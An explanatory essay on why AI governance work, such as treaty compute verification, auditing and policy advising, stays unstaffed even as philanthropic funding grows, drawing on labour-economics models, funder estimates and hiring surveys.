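# Why some AI governance problems stay unstaffed even when funding is available

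## What does it mean for a problem to stay unstaffed when money is available?

AI governance consists of the laws, institutions and company practices that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Part of the field deals with catastrophic risks: that someone uses advanced AI to build a biological weapon, that a small group uses it to seize power, or that people lose control of it. Governments, companies and charities employ people to work on these problems. Much of the charitable money comes from a handful of funders, the largest of which is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

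The work consists of fairly concrete jobs. A tester at the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre tries to find out whether a new AI model could help an amateur produce a dangerous virus or break into a power company's network. An adviser to a legislator or minister reads the test results and works out what rule, if any, should follow. An independent auditor checks whether an AI company does what it promised in its published safety policy. A verification engineer designs ways for one country to confirm that another is keeping an agreement on AI, for example by monitoring the chips in its data centres.

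An unstaffed problem is a recognised governance task that few or no qualified people are working on, although someone would pay for the work. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) named specialised auditors and verification technology among dozens of projects that his employer, Coefficient Giving, wants someone to start. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving staff reported that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. Their examples included policy advice in neglected countries and AI information security.

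### Why a job stands empty

The simplest reason a problem stays unstaffed is lack of money. If an audit group has found a good auditor but can't pay the salary, a grant solves the problem within weeks. Such work is funding-constrained, meaning that lack of money is the main thing holding it back and another grant soon gets more of it done.

In other cases the salary is funded but nobody suitable takes the job. There may be only a few dozen people who could do it, most of them content in their current jobs, or nobody may have been trained to do it yet. Such work is talent-constrained, meaning that a lack of suitable people is what mainly limits it, and another grant produces little extra work for some time.

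A job can also stay empty because people who are able and willing to do it aren't allowed to. A government may reserve a post for its own citizens, or for people with a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information, granted after a background investigation. Tax law may bar a charity from paying for the task. Training more foreign experts does not help fill a post that only citizens may hold. From outside, though, such a post looks much like a talent-constrained one, because both are funded but empty.

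Using the word "shortage" loosely blurs these cases. In *Can occupational labor shortages be identified using available data?*, Veneri (1999) sorted the meanings economists had given the word. David Blank and George Stigler described one in 1957, in which fewer people do a job than some social goal requires, as when a country has too few teachers for the class size it has chosen. They rejected this meaning because it lacked clear criteria, according to Köllő, Nagy and Tóth in *How to Define Labour Shortage*. In the 1960s Walter Franke and Irvin Sobel proposed a stricter definition, under which a shortage exists when employers offering going salaries cannot, over an extended period, find enough qualified people for positions already budgeted for.

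Claims about AI governance shift between the two definitions. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders that opened in September 2026, refers to "critical, basic problems that no one owns". This is a shortage measured against a goal, so its apparent size depends on the funder's view of what the world needs. Muehlhauser's account of hiring at Coefficient Giving fits the stricter definition. The organisation routinely hires fewer grantmakers (the staff who find, assess and recommend grants) in a recruitment round than it planned, and in May 2026 it extended a deadline because too few people had applied.

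A budgeted post that stays vacant is better evidence of an unstaffed problem than a list of desirable projects, but vacancy counts miss jobs that were never created. Köllő and his co-authors report that more than 80 per cent of industrial companies in Hungary complained of a labour shortage, while their vacancies came to barely two per cent. Part of the gap arises because many firms never create jobs they think they can't fill. Vacancy counts also leave out the posts that an audit organisation would advertise if someone founded it.

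### Why higher pay ends some shortages and not others

Economists have long been suspicious of the idea of a lasting labour shortage, because when demand for some kind of worker rises, wages should rise, more people should come forward, and the gap should close. Freeman and Salzman, in a book on American engineers, therefore ask what exactly a shortage is. Lemieux (2026) argues in *There Is No Labor Shortage* that the high wages of American fibre-optic installers simply show that they are in demand. Köllő and colleagues cite some evidence for this suspicion from a study of Russian firms, in which those that complained of shortages paid less than average and did not raise wages in response. Pay is therefore the first thing to check when an AI governance post is said to be impossible to fill.

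How much raising pay helps depends on the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage change in the number of suitable people willing to take a job divided by the percentage change in pay. If the elasticity is constant, doubling pay multiplies the number of suitable, willing people by 2 raised to the power of the elasticity.

Suppose two hypothetical posts each pay $100,000. The first is for a policy researcher who can write clear briefings. Twenty qualified people would accept it, and the elasticity is 3, so doubling the pay would raise the number eightfold, to 160. The second is for a verification engineer who knows both chip design and arms control and already holds a clearance. Three people would accept it, and the elasticity is 0.1, so doubling the pay would raise the number to about 3.2, or one extra candidate for every five such posts. Higher pay attracts many more candidates to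 the first post because thousands of people who can write a briefing currently do other work. Very few people have spent ten years in two unrelated professions, and offering a higher salary today does not create more of them.

In *Is There Monopsony in the Labor Market?*, Staiger, Spetz and Phibbs (2010) used a wage change at US veterans' hospitals as a natural experiment and estimated that the short-run elasticity of nurse supply to a single hospital was about 0.1. This estimate doesn't cover the supply of nurses to the whole profession, so it can't be applied directly to AI governance. But they also found that other hospitals responded by changing their own wages. A government testing centre that raises its pay may likewise find that competing employers, including the AI companies themselves, raise theirs.

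Raising pay for one hard-to-fill post can also cost far more than one salary. Veneri points out that employers may have to raise the pay of existing staff too, to avoid resentment. Suppose an organisation has ten specialists earning $100,000 each and can hire an eleventh only for $200,000. If it raises everyone to that level, its annual wage bill goes from $1 million to $2.2 million, so the extra hire costs $1.2 million a year.

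The supply of workers usually responds more to pay over time, because people can retrain. For most specialist posts, the important quantity is therefore the lead time between deciding to fill a role and having someone able to do it, including training and vetting. *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets* (Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn, 2018) describes a case in which higher pay worked. In the early 2000s, many American petroleum engineers were retiring just as oil prices and exploration picked up, and starting salaries rose dramatically. Universities quadrupled the number of petroleum graduates, but this took from 2003 to 2013. Petroleum engineering also had an established degree, which much of AI governance lacks, so students who noticed the salaries knew what to study.

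Shortages can last even while pay rises every year. In *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, Arrow and Capron (1959) tried to explain why American employers had complained for much of the 1950s that they could not find enough engineers and scientists. They argued that demand kept rising before salaries could catch up. Employers need time to notice that the current salary is too low and raise it, and workers need time to hear of the increase and act. If demand has grown again by then, the new salary is also too low. This "dynamic shortage", as they called it, requires a rapid and persistent rise in demand, a supply of workers that responds little to pay, and slow reactions from employers and workers.

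Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked out the mathematics for many linked markets. For a single market it reduces to a few lines. Let X be the shortage, that is, the number of posts minus the number of people willing to fill them at the current salary p. Salaries rise in proportion to the shortage:

dp/dt = kX

Here k measures how fast employers react. Each unit of extra pay brings in *a* more people and leads employers to drop *b* posts, while demand grows by *e* posts a year for outside reasons. The shortage then changes at the rate

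dX/dt = e − k(a + b)X

and it settles at X = e / [k(a + b)], which is above zero for as long as demand keeps growing.

Suppose, for illustration, that funders and governments add 20 posts a year, every extra $10,000 of salary attracts 15 people and removes 5 posts, and employers raise pay by $200 a year for each post they cannot fill. The number of empty posts then settles at 50, even though salaries rise by $10,000 every year. If employers react twice as fast, it settles at 25. If they react at the original speed but each $10,000 attracts only 5 people, it settles at 100, and salaries rise by $20,000 a year.

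In this model, k is zero where a regulation fixes salaries, so the shortage grows for as long as demand does. Veneri's example is an American school system that must pay mathematics teachers on the same scale as other teachers, even if a bank would pay them more. Many government pay scales work similarly. Arrow also showed that when workers can move between markets, rising demand in some of them pushes up pay in all of them. AI companies' demand for machine-learning engineers can therefore raise the going rate for a government tester even if the government adds no posts.

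In this model, a dynamic shortage fades without any special remedy once demand stops growing. Part of the present shortage in AI governance may be of this kind, because funding for the field has grown very fast.

### The doubling test

Any job can mostly be classified by asking what doubling its funding tomorrow would change within one year, what it would change within five years, and what it would never change.

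When an employer has money to hire a policy researcher, good people apply and the extra work begins within the year. Money to hire a verification engineer achieves almost nothing in the first year, because outbidding another employer for a specialist only moves the vacancy. Within five years, money spent on training could produce several new engineers if somebody was able to teach them, but experienced mentors are also scarce. If the law reserves a post for citizens, money cannot make a foreign expert eligible while that rule stands.

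Whether more money fills a post depends on what it buys. If nobody suitable is applying, doubling the number of posts at the same salary just doubles the vacancies. Higher salaries can draw qualified people from other jobs, and training can produce them if none exist yet. An employer can also change the job. When registered nurses were scarce in the late 1980s, American hospitals gave more of the work to nursing aides and licensed practical nurses, as Veneri recounts. An organisation that cannot find one person who understands both chips and treaties might likewise hire two people to work together, though this would require a second salary and a good deal of coordination. So a job that looks talent-constrained as advertised may be partly funding-constrained.

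### How much money is available

Philanthropic funding for AI safety rose steeply in 2026. According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year, including $352 million committed in August.

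The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the small grantmaking platform Manifund keeps up to date, gives estimates for thirteen funders. The table shows the six largest and combines the rest.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
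| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | about 32 | about 138 |

The rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both sums are rough because many entries are best guesses and some money is counted twice, when one funder gives through another. The Longview figure is a target from a recruitment page that has since been taken down, and by 1 November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its grants in this area. The totals also cover all of AI safety, including technical research that needs expensive computing, so the sum available for governance is smaller. Even allowing generously for these problems, the field's income probably more than doubled in a year.

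The available money may grow much further. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), Ben Smith's interview with Alexander Berger, gives a figure of $40 billion for the expected increase in giving that many funders now plan around. The technology news site TNW traced that figure to an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff estimated the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion, which would provide about $37 billion a year at a 10 per cent payout. That sum is for every charitable cause, and most of it depends on the value of shares in two companies.

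A narrower projection, *AI safety philanthropic capital*, arrives at a target of $6.84 billion a year for AI safety and compares it with what the field could usefully spend given the people it has. It projects that the field could not absorb the full amount until 2033. That date is not very reliable because it depends on one author's assumptions about how quickly talent grows. It is more plausible that funding can outgrow the field's capacity to use it, since a donor can double a budget much faster than an organisation can double its experienced staff, which takes years.

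### Is talent really the constraint?

People who work in the field mostly believe that money is available. The best-known statement of this view comes from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders of work on existential risks, which are threats of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 of them let their answers be published. The published summary lists several points of broad consensus, including that talent, not funding, is the binding constraint on AI safety.

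That finding about talent is often cited with the number 59, which makes it seem better supported than it is. The survey asked about the probability of catastrophe, when human-level AI will arrive, and which risks and sub-fields deserve more resources, but it did not ask about this finding. The finding is a summary of memos that attendees wrote for the meeting, and the organisers did not say how many memos made the point or disputed it.

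The guest list is a further difficulty. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with a particular cluster of views, given them memos by prominent members of that cluster, and then presented the results as the opinion of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the cluster accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of thinking on the subject. The organisers accepted part of this, but replied that attendees' own votes had soon decided which memos were prominent and that many people had probably answered before reading any. The reply does not help much on the question of talent, because the memos are the evidence. Leaders of organisations that already have funding also see the problem as employers, so they can easily see a shortage of good applicants but are less likely to notice a group that closed for lack of money.

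The survey's median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could automate more than 90 per cent of jobs by 2033. On that timetable, workers who arrived after a lead time like the petroleum engineers' would come too late to matter. Asked which sub-fields most needed significantly more resources, respondents most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research ranked tenth of fourteen.

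Coefficient Giving's own experience supports the talent view more directly, since it has money and says staff time is the main limit on its impact. Even so, the writer Scott Alexander, who has served as a temporary grantmaker for another fund, replied to Muehlhauser that he could name five organisations able to make good use of another $10 million. Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a strong group may still lack money. It may want donors other than Coefficient Giving, or its next project may fall below the funder's bar. It may also be waiting in a queue because nobody at the funder has time to assess it, in which case the funder's shortage of staff is causing the applicant's shortage of money.

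The view that talent is scarcer than money fits political advocacy worst. Eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying in the United States in 2025, though not all of it concerned AI. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the main groups lobbying for safety rules, spent $310,000. Much charitable money cannot legally fund unlimited lobbying, and several large funders are wary of controversy, so only a small share of the field's income goes to political advocacy.

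A gap in spending does not by itself prove that more money would be well spent, because advocacy groups might also be unable to find good lobbyists. But there are at least some signs that people are waiting for these jobs. One British lobbyist with five or six years' experience and good government contacts described looking for a post in AI safety for six months to a year and seeing one or two suitable openings. If a funder doubled the budget for that kind of work, the first new post could plausibly be filled within the year.

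## Why are people with the right combination of skills so rare?

Many of the hardest posts to fill in AI governance require two or three skills that people rarely learn together. Chip design, computer security and policy work each employ plenty of people, so a recruiter who looks at each profession separately may see no shortage. Far fewer people have all three skills, because each extra requirement rules out most of those who met the earlier ones.

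Suppose a funder wants a chip engineer with policy experience and security expertise, and the world has 100,000 chip engineers. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If 2 per cent of them have policy experience, 2,000 remain. If 5 per cent of those also have security expertise, 100 remain. If 10 per cent of those would leave their current job for this one, the funder has 10 candidates. In general:

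candidates = N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

N is the size of the starting profession, and each p is the share of the remaining people who meet the next requirement.

Higher pay raises only the last share, the fraction of suitable engineers willing to move. If it doubles that share to 20 per cent, the pool grows to 20 people. Even if every suitable engineer agreed to move, the pool would be limited to 100 until more were trained. Dropping a requirement can enlarge the pool much more. If the job didn't require security expertise, the funder would have 200 candidates at the original pay. Requiring the engineer to be a citizen or hold a clearance shrinks the pool, because it multiplies the total by another fraction.

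The number of people with the right combination also depends on whether the skills are correlated. A recruiter may know that 5 per cent of all chip engineers have security expertise, but not what share of those with policy experience do. The two shares are equal only if the skills are independent. If governments tend to ask security specialists for advice, the share among engineers with policy experience will be higher than 5 per cent. It will be lower if building a career in one field leaves too little time for the other.

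| Share of engineers with policy experience who also have security expertise | Engineers with both | Candidates, if 10 per cent would move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent (the skills rarely go together) | 20 | 2 |
| 5 per cent (the skills are independent) | 100 | 10 |
| 20 per cent (the skills often go together) | 400 | 40 |
| 100 per cent (the largest possible overlap) | 2,000 | 200 |

In the third row, the correlation between the two skills is only about 0.1 (1 would be a perfect correlation), but when skills are rare, even a weak correlation can quadruple the number of candidates. Willingness to move may also depend on the skills. Engineers who have both are probably well paid and hard to recruit, though someone who has already worked on policy may care about it more than most colleagues do. An estimate made by multiplying guesses can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten, so it is better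 to count actual people where possible.

### Which combinations employers have asked for

*AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See* (Hazell, December 2023) described twelve kinds of people whom Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, hoped to help enter the field. The list drew partly on conversations with AI governance experts about what the field lacked. Open Philanthropy offered to pay for graduate study, unpaid internships, self-study and time between careers.

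| Existing background | Hoped-for work |
|---|---|
| Hardware engineer at a chip or cloud company | Policies that use hardware to reduce AI risks |
| Machine-learning researcher | Model evaluations and threat assessments |
| Information security specialist from a major technology company | Protecting advanced AI systems from theft |
| Professional with ten or more years' experience and management skills | Policy work in the US, UK or EU |
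| Washington policy professional with a record of changing policy, ideally with both parties | AI policy |
| Lawyer or legal scholar in technology, antitrust or liability | Legal questions about frontier AI |
| US national security expert who knows treaties | Reports on the security implications of AI |
| Experienced academic and mentor | Founding an AI governance institute at a leading university |
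| Biologist who has worked on biosecurity policy | Threats that combine AI and biotechnology |
| Writer suited to journalism | Coverage of the risks and benefits of AI |
| Economist of growth | Forecasts of AI's economic effects |
| Technology policy expert who has helped set standards | AI safety standards |

Most of these profiles combine long experience in an older profession with a new interest in AI. This is less demanding than requiring three separate skills, but some profiles already require experience in two careers. For example, few biologists have helped write biosecurity policy, and only some of those who have want to work on AI.

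Organisations hiring for AI governance in 2023 most wanted people who could develop concrete policy proposals. This requires judging whether a policy would do more good than harm and working out which official would have to do what, and few candidates could do both.

Two years later, employers were still short of people who understood government. MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. In governance, interviewees said the main shortage was of people who knew policy and had worked directly in government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how regulation is made. Interviewees also wanted people who could explain technical matters to non-experts, work with those who disagree with them, and accept partial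 wins.

These findings are one interviewer's impressions, mostly from interviews about technical research, so they are limited evidence about governance. But MATS supplies employers with technically strong candidates, so it had little reason to invent a weakness in them.

Some of the people on Hazell's list have become easier to find. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives one person's estimate that full-time staff in non-technical AI safety work rose from about 100 in 2022 to 500 in 2025, while technical staff rose from about 300 to 600. Machine-learning researchers who evaluate models now have several possible employers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute. Milton (2026) writes in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that the institute has persuaded technical staff from American AI developers to spend time in government.

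Security and hardware specialists remain hard to find. The funder Coefficient Giving warned in *Navigators Incubator*, its 2026 call for people to work on AI security, that most people working on catastrophic AI risk lack the necessary information security experience, and it told applicants they would belong to a very small pool of qualified people. In *Day 2 Opening Remarks*, Heim told a Washington conference that technical AI policy had grown from a niche into a field that could attract 200 or 300 people, but that it was still a "rare occasion" to have hardware engineers there. The careers charity 80,000 Hours reports in *Technical governance* that policy organisations have far more open technical roles than qualified people to fill them, though it gives no count.

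Some AI governance jobs, like nuclear engineering, take years to learn, but there is a case for scepticism about AI skill shortages in general. *AI hiring is hard, but that doesn't mean there's a skills gap*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, concludes that any shortage probably affects only a few highly specialised roles. It quotes the economist David Autor, who points out that most AI tools do not take years to learn, unlike surgery and nuclear engineering, where the delay is five to ten years. The growth in generalists since 2022 fits this view.

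### Designing checks on an AI treaty

One such job is designing ways to verify compliance with an international agreement. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit how many AI chips each could use, or how much computation could go into training a single model. Each would want proof that the other was complying, but would refuse any inspection that let the other steal its models or its companies' data.

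Computing power is the obvious thing to check because, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains, it is physical, measurable and mostly controlled by a few companies, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides the inspectors' task into making sure that the data centres they monitor follow the rules, that every new chip goes to a monitored data centre, and that nobody has a hidden data centre.

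Koopmanschap and Barten collected the measures from eight treaty proposals, which together call for people from many professions. Monitoring a known data centre takes cryptographers, chip security experts and on-site inspectors. Tracking new chips takes people who understand chip factories, export controls and smugglers' financial trails. To find hidden data centres, governments would need analysts of satellite images and power consumption, spies, and people who can interview whistleblowers.

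Hidden data centres are the hardest part. Satellites can reliably find facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large facilities accounted for only 15 per cent of the chips. Whoever writes the treaty needs to know this before choosing a limit, because a limit that a small data centre could break is of little use if inspectors cannot find one.

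Monitoring a known data centre is more tractable, but it too needs several kinds of expertise. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes one way to do it:

1. Engineers attach devices called network taps to the cables between the servers.
2. The taps turn the passing data into hashes, which are short fingerprints that do not reveal the data. The inspector keeps the hashes, and the data centre's owner keeps the data.
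3. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner must put the matching data into a sealed set of computers.
4. Those computers check the data, for instance by repeating the computation, and disclose only what both sides have agreed to disclose.

A networking engineer can work out where the taps should go, and a cryptographer can design the hashes. Repeating the computation takes a machine-learning engineer, because the same model can produce slightly different results from the same input. A hardware security specialist has to make sure that neither government has tampered with the equipment.

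Someone also has to decide what happens when a hash does not match. The owner may have cheated, or a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in a memory chip. The agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every mismatch as cheating, but if they excuse every mismatch, owners can cheat and blame the hardware. People who have worked on nuclear or chemical weapons inspections are the most likely to know how to handle this, but few of them are also cryptographers.

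*All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, which Cankaya wrote after a workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley, lists the specialists the field was looking for. The engineers range from cryptographers to people who build hardware for high-frequency trading. The list also includes arms control veterans, diplomats and people who know the Chinese AI industry.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, says that experience in computer security research is especially useful for this work. But even security experts have things to learn, because in their usual work they can trust somebody, such as the chip's designer or the cloud company. Under a treaty, the designer, the manufacturer, the cloud company and the user may all be helping their government to cheat. Several security experts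 interviewed for the paper remarked that this differed from the threats they normally consider. As of early 2025, the problems that the paper lists were mostly receiving little or no work.

Very few people design this technology full time. Milton estimated in August 2026 that about 15 engineers worldwide did so, on fewer than a dozen projects, and that total spending to date was below £15 million. Milton runs Amodo, a British company that does this work, and was urging the UK government to support the field. Someone in that position has a reason to make the field look neglected but probably also knows most of the people in it.

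The estimate covers only engineers working on technology for international agreements, so it leaves out many people with related skills. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), an Oxford report, has 27 authors. Over 100 researchers and engineers attended the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting on how outsiders can check claims about AI systems. For comparison, 80,000 Hours' *Expert in AI hardware* estimated that the equivalent of 10 to 20 full-time staff, excluding forecasters, were working on compute governance because of existential risk in mid-2023. Compute governance is the wider field of governing AI through its hardware.

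Until recently hardly anyone paid for this work, so the small workforce doesn't prove a lack of talent. The only exceptions Baker and colleagues could point to were $4.1 million in grants in 2024 and between $2 million and $10 million that another funder expected to give from 2025. Sums like these employ few engineers. The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are also still in research and development, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so nobody has had the chance to spend a career installing them.

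By 2026, though, paid jobs were available. In May, RAND, Amodo and the startup Lucid Computing were hiring people to build prototypes, and the Singapore AI Safety Hub has advertised on the effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* for a technical lead. If the number of engineers now rises in step with funding, the field was mainly funding-constrained, but if the adverts stay up and the same 15 people move between employers, it is talent-constrained.

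### Can a team do the job instead?

Splitting the skills between several people makes an employer's search much easier. In the invented example, 5,000 chip engineers have security expertise, and if the same 10 per cent are willing to move, the employer has 500 candidates instead of ten. The employer would also have to find a colleague who knows policy, but that search would be fairly easy too because many people already work in the field.

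Much verification research already happens this way. For the RAND paper, Baker devised the framework, interviewed 18 experts and wrote most of the text, Kulp focused on hardware and its security, and Oliver Marks worked on repeating computations and measuring power use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which describes a design for network taps, lists six author affiliations, including an Oxford laboratory and a German technical university.

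Nuclear arms control is an encouraging precedent. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, scientists, engineers, diplomats and funders developed nuclear verification together. The United States and the Soviet Union tested methods jointly. Britain staged mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to see whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets.

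Teams work well when somebody can divide the job into parts and state what each part must do. A networking engineer who knows nothing about treaties can build a tap that copies traffic without altering it. In 2023, employers could contract out technical questions like this. They had more trouble contracting out questions such as how good decentralised AI training will become, because deciding exactly what to ask was part of the work.

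Many questions in verification are not yet well defined. Amodo's engineers want companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most, since some tools can check only one kind of claim. The design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* depends on a guess that governments and companies will accept monitoring if it costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1 per cent. The draft invites experts in policy, security and engineering to correct such guesses. If a team guesses wrong, it may spend two years on a device that no government will allow into a data centre. A diplomat on the team can prevent this only by understanding the engineering well enough to notice that it depends on a political assumption.

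Combining the parts of a verification system is also difficult. Baker and colleagues observe that researchers have explored many verification mechanisms, but that it is largely unclear how to combine them without creating new vulnerabilities. Even if a specialist has checked each component thoroughly, an attacker can still exploit a gap between two of them.

Teams have the most trouble with tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience but cannot easily write down. MATS's interviewees considered much knowledge of government tacit, including political timing, relationships across party lines and ways of getting things through a bureaucracy. They thought people acquire it from mentors and government internships, and cannot get it by reading alone.

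A former congressional aide can bring this knowledge to a team but can't hand it over the way a cryptographer can hand over a design. The aide has to attend the meetings, and the engineers have to trust the aide's judgement even when the aide can't fully explain it. If the team instead sends an engineer with a well-written memo, the engineer may not realise that a polite question from a committee's staff means the proposal has no chance.

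Some offices also have room for only one adviser. A legislator who can afford a single technology adviser needs someone who understands test results and knows what the committee could do about them before a vote. Small organisations have a similar difficulty. By Milton's count, fewer than three verification projects worldwide have more than five full-time staff, so most projects cannot employ a specialist for every skill.

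Even a large team usually needs someone who can follow both the technical and the political discussion. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted call such a person a "bridge" and rate this ability among the most useful skills in technical governance. But a team needs only one or two. If ten such people each work with four specialists, 50 people can work on the problem. The limit is then how much time the ten can spare, since newcomers also need them as supervisors.

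AI models may supply some of the missing skills. MATS's interviewees reported that senior engineers got far more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accepted badly designed code without noticing. Similarly, a chip engineer who asks a model about treaty law may be unable to tell when the answer is wrong. Models have improved a lot since those interviews, so this problem may already matter less for written knowledge. It is less clear that they can replace years of experience in committee meetings.

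### Retraining specialists and matching company pay

A funder can also pay a specialist to learn the missing skill. Teaching policy to an experienced chip engineer usually takes less time than teaching chip design to an experienced policy adviser. According to 80,000 Hours, people gain the hardware expertise that AI governance most needs only after some years of studying or working with hardware, and industry jobs typically require a degree in computer engineering. Hardware experts with some AI governance experience can sometimes move directly into senior policy research.

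The Navigators Incubator gives a fair idea of how much time and money it takes for someone with one of the skills to learn the other. Its participants already have a background in security or something close to it. Coefficient Giving pays them for between six months and two years while they study an unsolved problem in AI security and work out how to tackle it, often by founding an organisation. It expects most of them to need about a year. It aims to match their current salary up to a cap, covers research expenses and helps with relocation.

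If participants each earn $300,000 and the cap is higher than that, paying 50 of them for a year would cost $15 million. That is less than 1 per cent of the roughly $1.85 billion that AI safety funders expected to give in 2026. If all 50 then went into verification, they would more than quadruple Milton's 15 engineers. Finding 50 suitable people is likely to be much harder than finding the $15 million. Applications for the first cohort closed in June 2026, so a participant who needs a year will not finish until 2027.

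AI companies want to hire many of the people that AI governance needs. In *Design Verification Engineer*, OpenAI advertises for experienced engineers to check that its custom chips work correctly. An engineer who can do that job has much of the background needed to design monitoring hardware. Some knowledge is also hard to get outside AI companies. MATS's interviewees said that nobody outside a leading company can learn to build safety measures into its products, and that companies mostly fill those jobs from their existing engineering staff.

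Non-profits can pay well by ordinary standards. RAND's *AI Security / Biosecurity Engineer* advert offered $118,500 to $261,400, depending on seniority, for a fixed-term post. Another RAND advert, for visiting AI security residents, listed experience of government cybersecurity policy, advising non-technical people, AI hardware and machine-learning software. Someone with all of these would have little trouble finding a permanent job in industry. 80,000 Hours warns hardware experts that they may find it hard to leave a high industry salary for policy work, and suggests that they save more than usual while they earn it.

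Charities have more freedom than governments to close the pay gap. Coefficient Giving tells founders of new AI safety organisations to budget for salaries that can compete for top talent, and describes pay as "usually a solvable problem". Its grants for new organisations start at $200,000 and can exceed $200 million, so it can afford to fund such salaries. But matching an AI company's salary may not be enough, because employees of these companies often own shares that could be worth far more than their pay.

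More people may be willing to move than the pay gap suggests. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, and many of the signatories probably lack relevant skills. But if 1 per cent of them became verification engineers, the field would grow by about two-thirds.

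Some people may be able to do related work without leaving their current jobs. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype of "provable inference", a way to prove which model produced a given output. Auditors could use it to confirm that a company is running the model they tested, and customers may want it too. Companies meeting this demand could train engineers whom a treaty body would later need to hire, although the body would have to compete with those companies for them.

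## Why do so few newcomers become senior staff?

Retraining an experienced engineer takes less time than training a beginner, but somebody had to train that engineer too. Many people who want to work on AI governance are early in their careers. The field needs some of them to become senior staff, who can run projects without guidance and supervise others.

Technical AI safety research has a fairly clear career path. A beginner takes an introductory course, and perhaps a more intensive one in machine learning. The next step is a fellowship, a paid programme of fixed length, often about three months, in which the newcomer works on a project with an experienced mentor. An organisation may then hire the fellow into a junior job. After some years of supervised work, the junior can choose good projects, manage other people and eventually lead a team. Other kinds of work lack some of these steps.

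| Kind of work | Usual way in | What is missing or scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Course, then fellowship | Junior jobs with a supervisor |
| Governance research and policy | Fellowship or government internship | Junior jobs with a supervisor, and time inside government |
| Advocacy | Earlier career in politics or lobbying | Training for beginners, and junior jobs |
| Operations and field-building | Running a student group, or a personal contact | Fellowships, and a clear next step after them |

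Operations staff keep an organisation running. Field-builders recruit and train people, match candidates with employers and advise donors.

### How many people the fellowships train

The early steps are crowded. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of what people in the field had published about hiring up to late April 2026, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people were due to finish technical research fellowships that year. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. The review counts only 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships. Most of these had plenty of applicants, but at least a few left places empty, as did many technical programmes.

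Several of these figures are the reviewer's own estimates. The acceptance rates and the empty places come from the reviewer's then-unpublished research. The reviewer personally counted the governance fellowships and guessed that the number of people who finish them each year is in the "mid-hundreds". The figure of 2,000 to 2,500 is a forecast that organisers of training programmes were also using that April. The reviewer had been around AI safety for only four months and relied heavily on posts by staff of MATS and Coefficient Giving, which may have skewed the review.

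MATS, a large fellowship programme, has published an analysis of its summer 2026 admissions. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers, or 5.7 per cent. Of the 445 who chose the policy and strategy track, 17 received offers. Technical governance had 373 applicants and 20 offers. Some people appear in both counts because applicants could choose several tracks. According to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, the acceptance rate fell from 33 per cent in summer 2022 to 4.3 per cent in summer 2025.

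Low acceptance rates make the field look harder to enter than it is, because the same people apply to many programmes. Suppose the same 1,000 people apply to ten fellowships, each with 30 places. Each fellowship accepts 3 per cent of its applicants, but if nobody takes two places, 30 per cent of the people get one.

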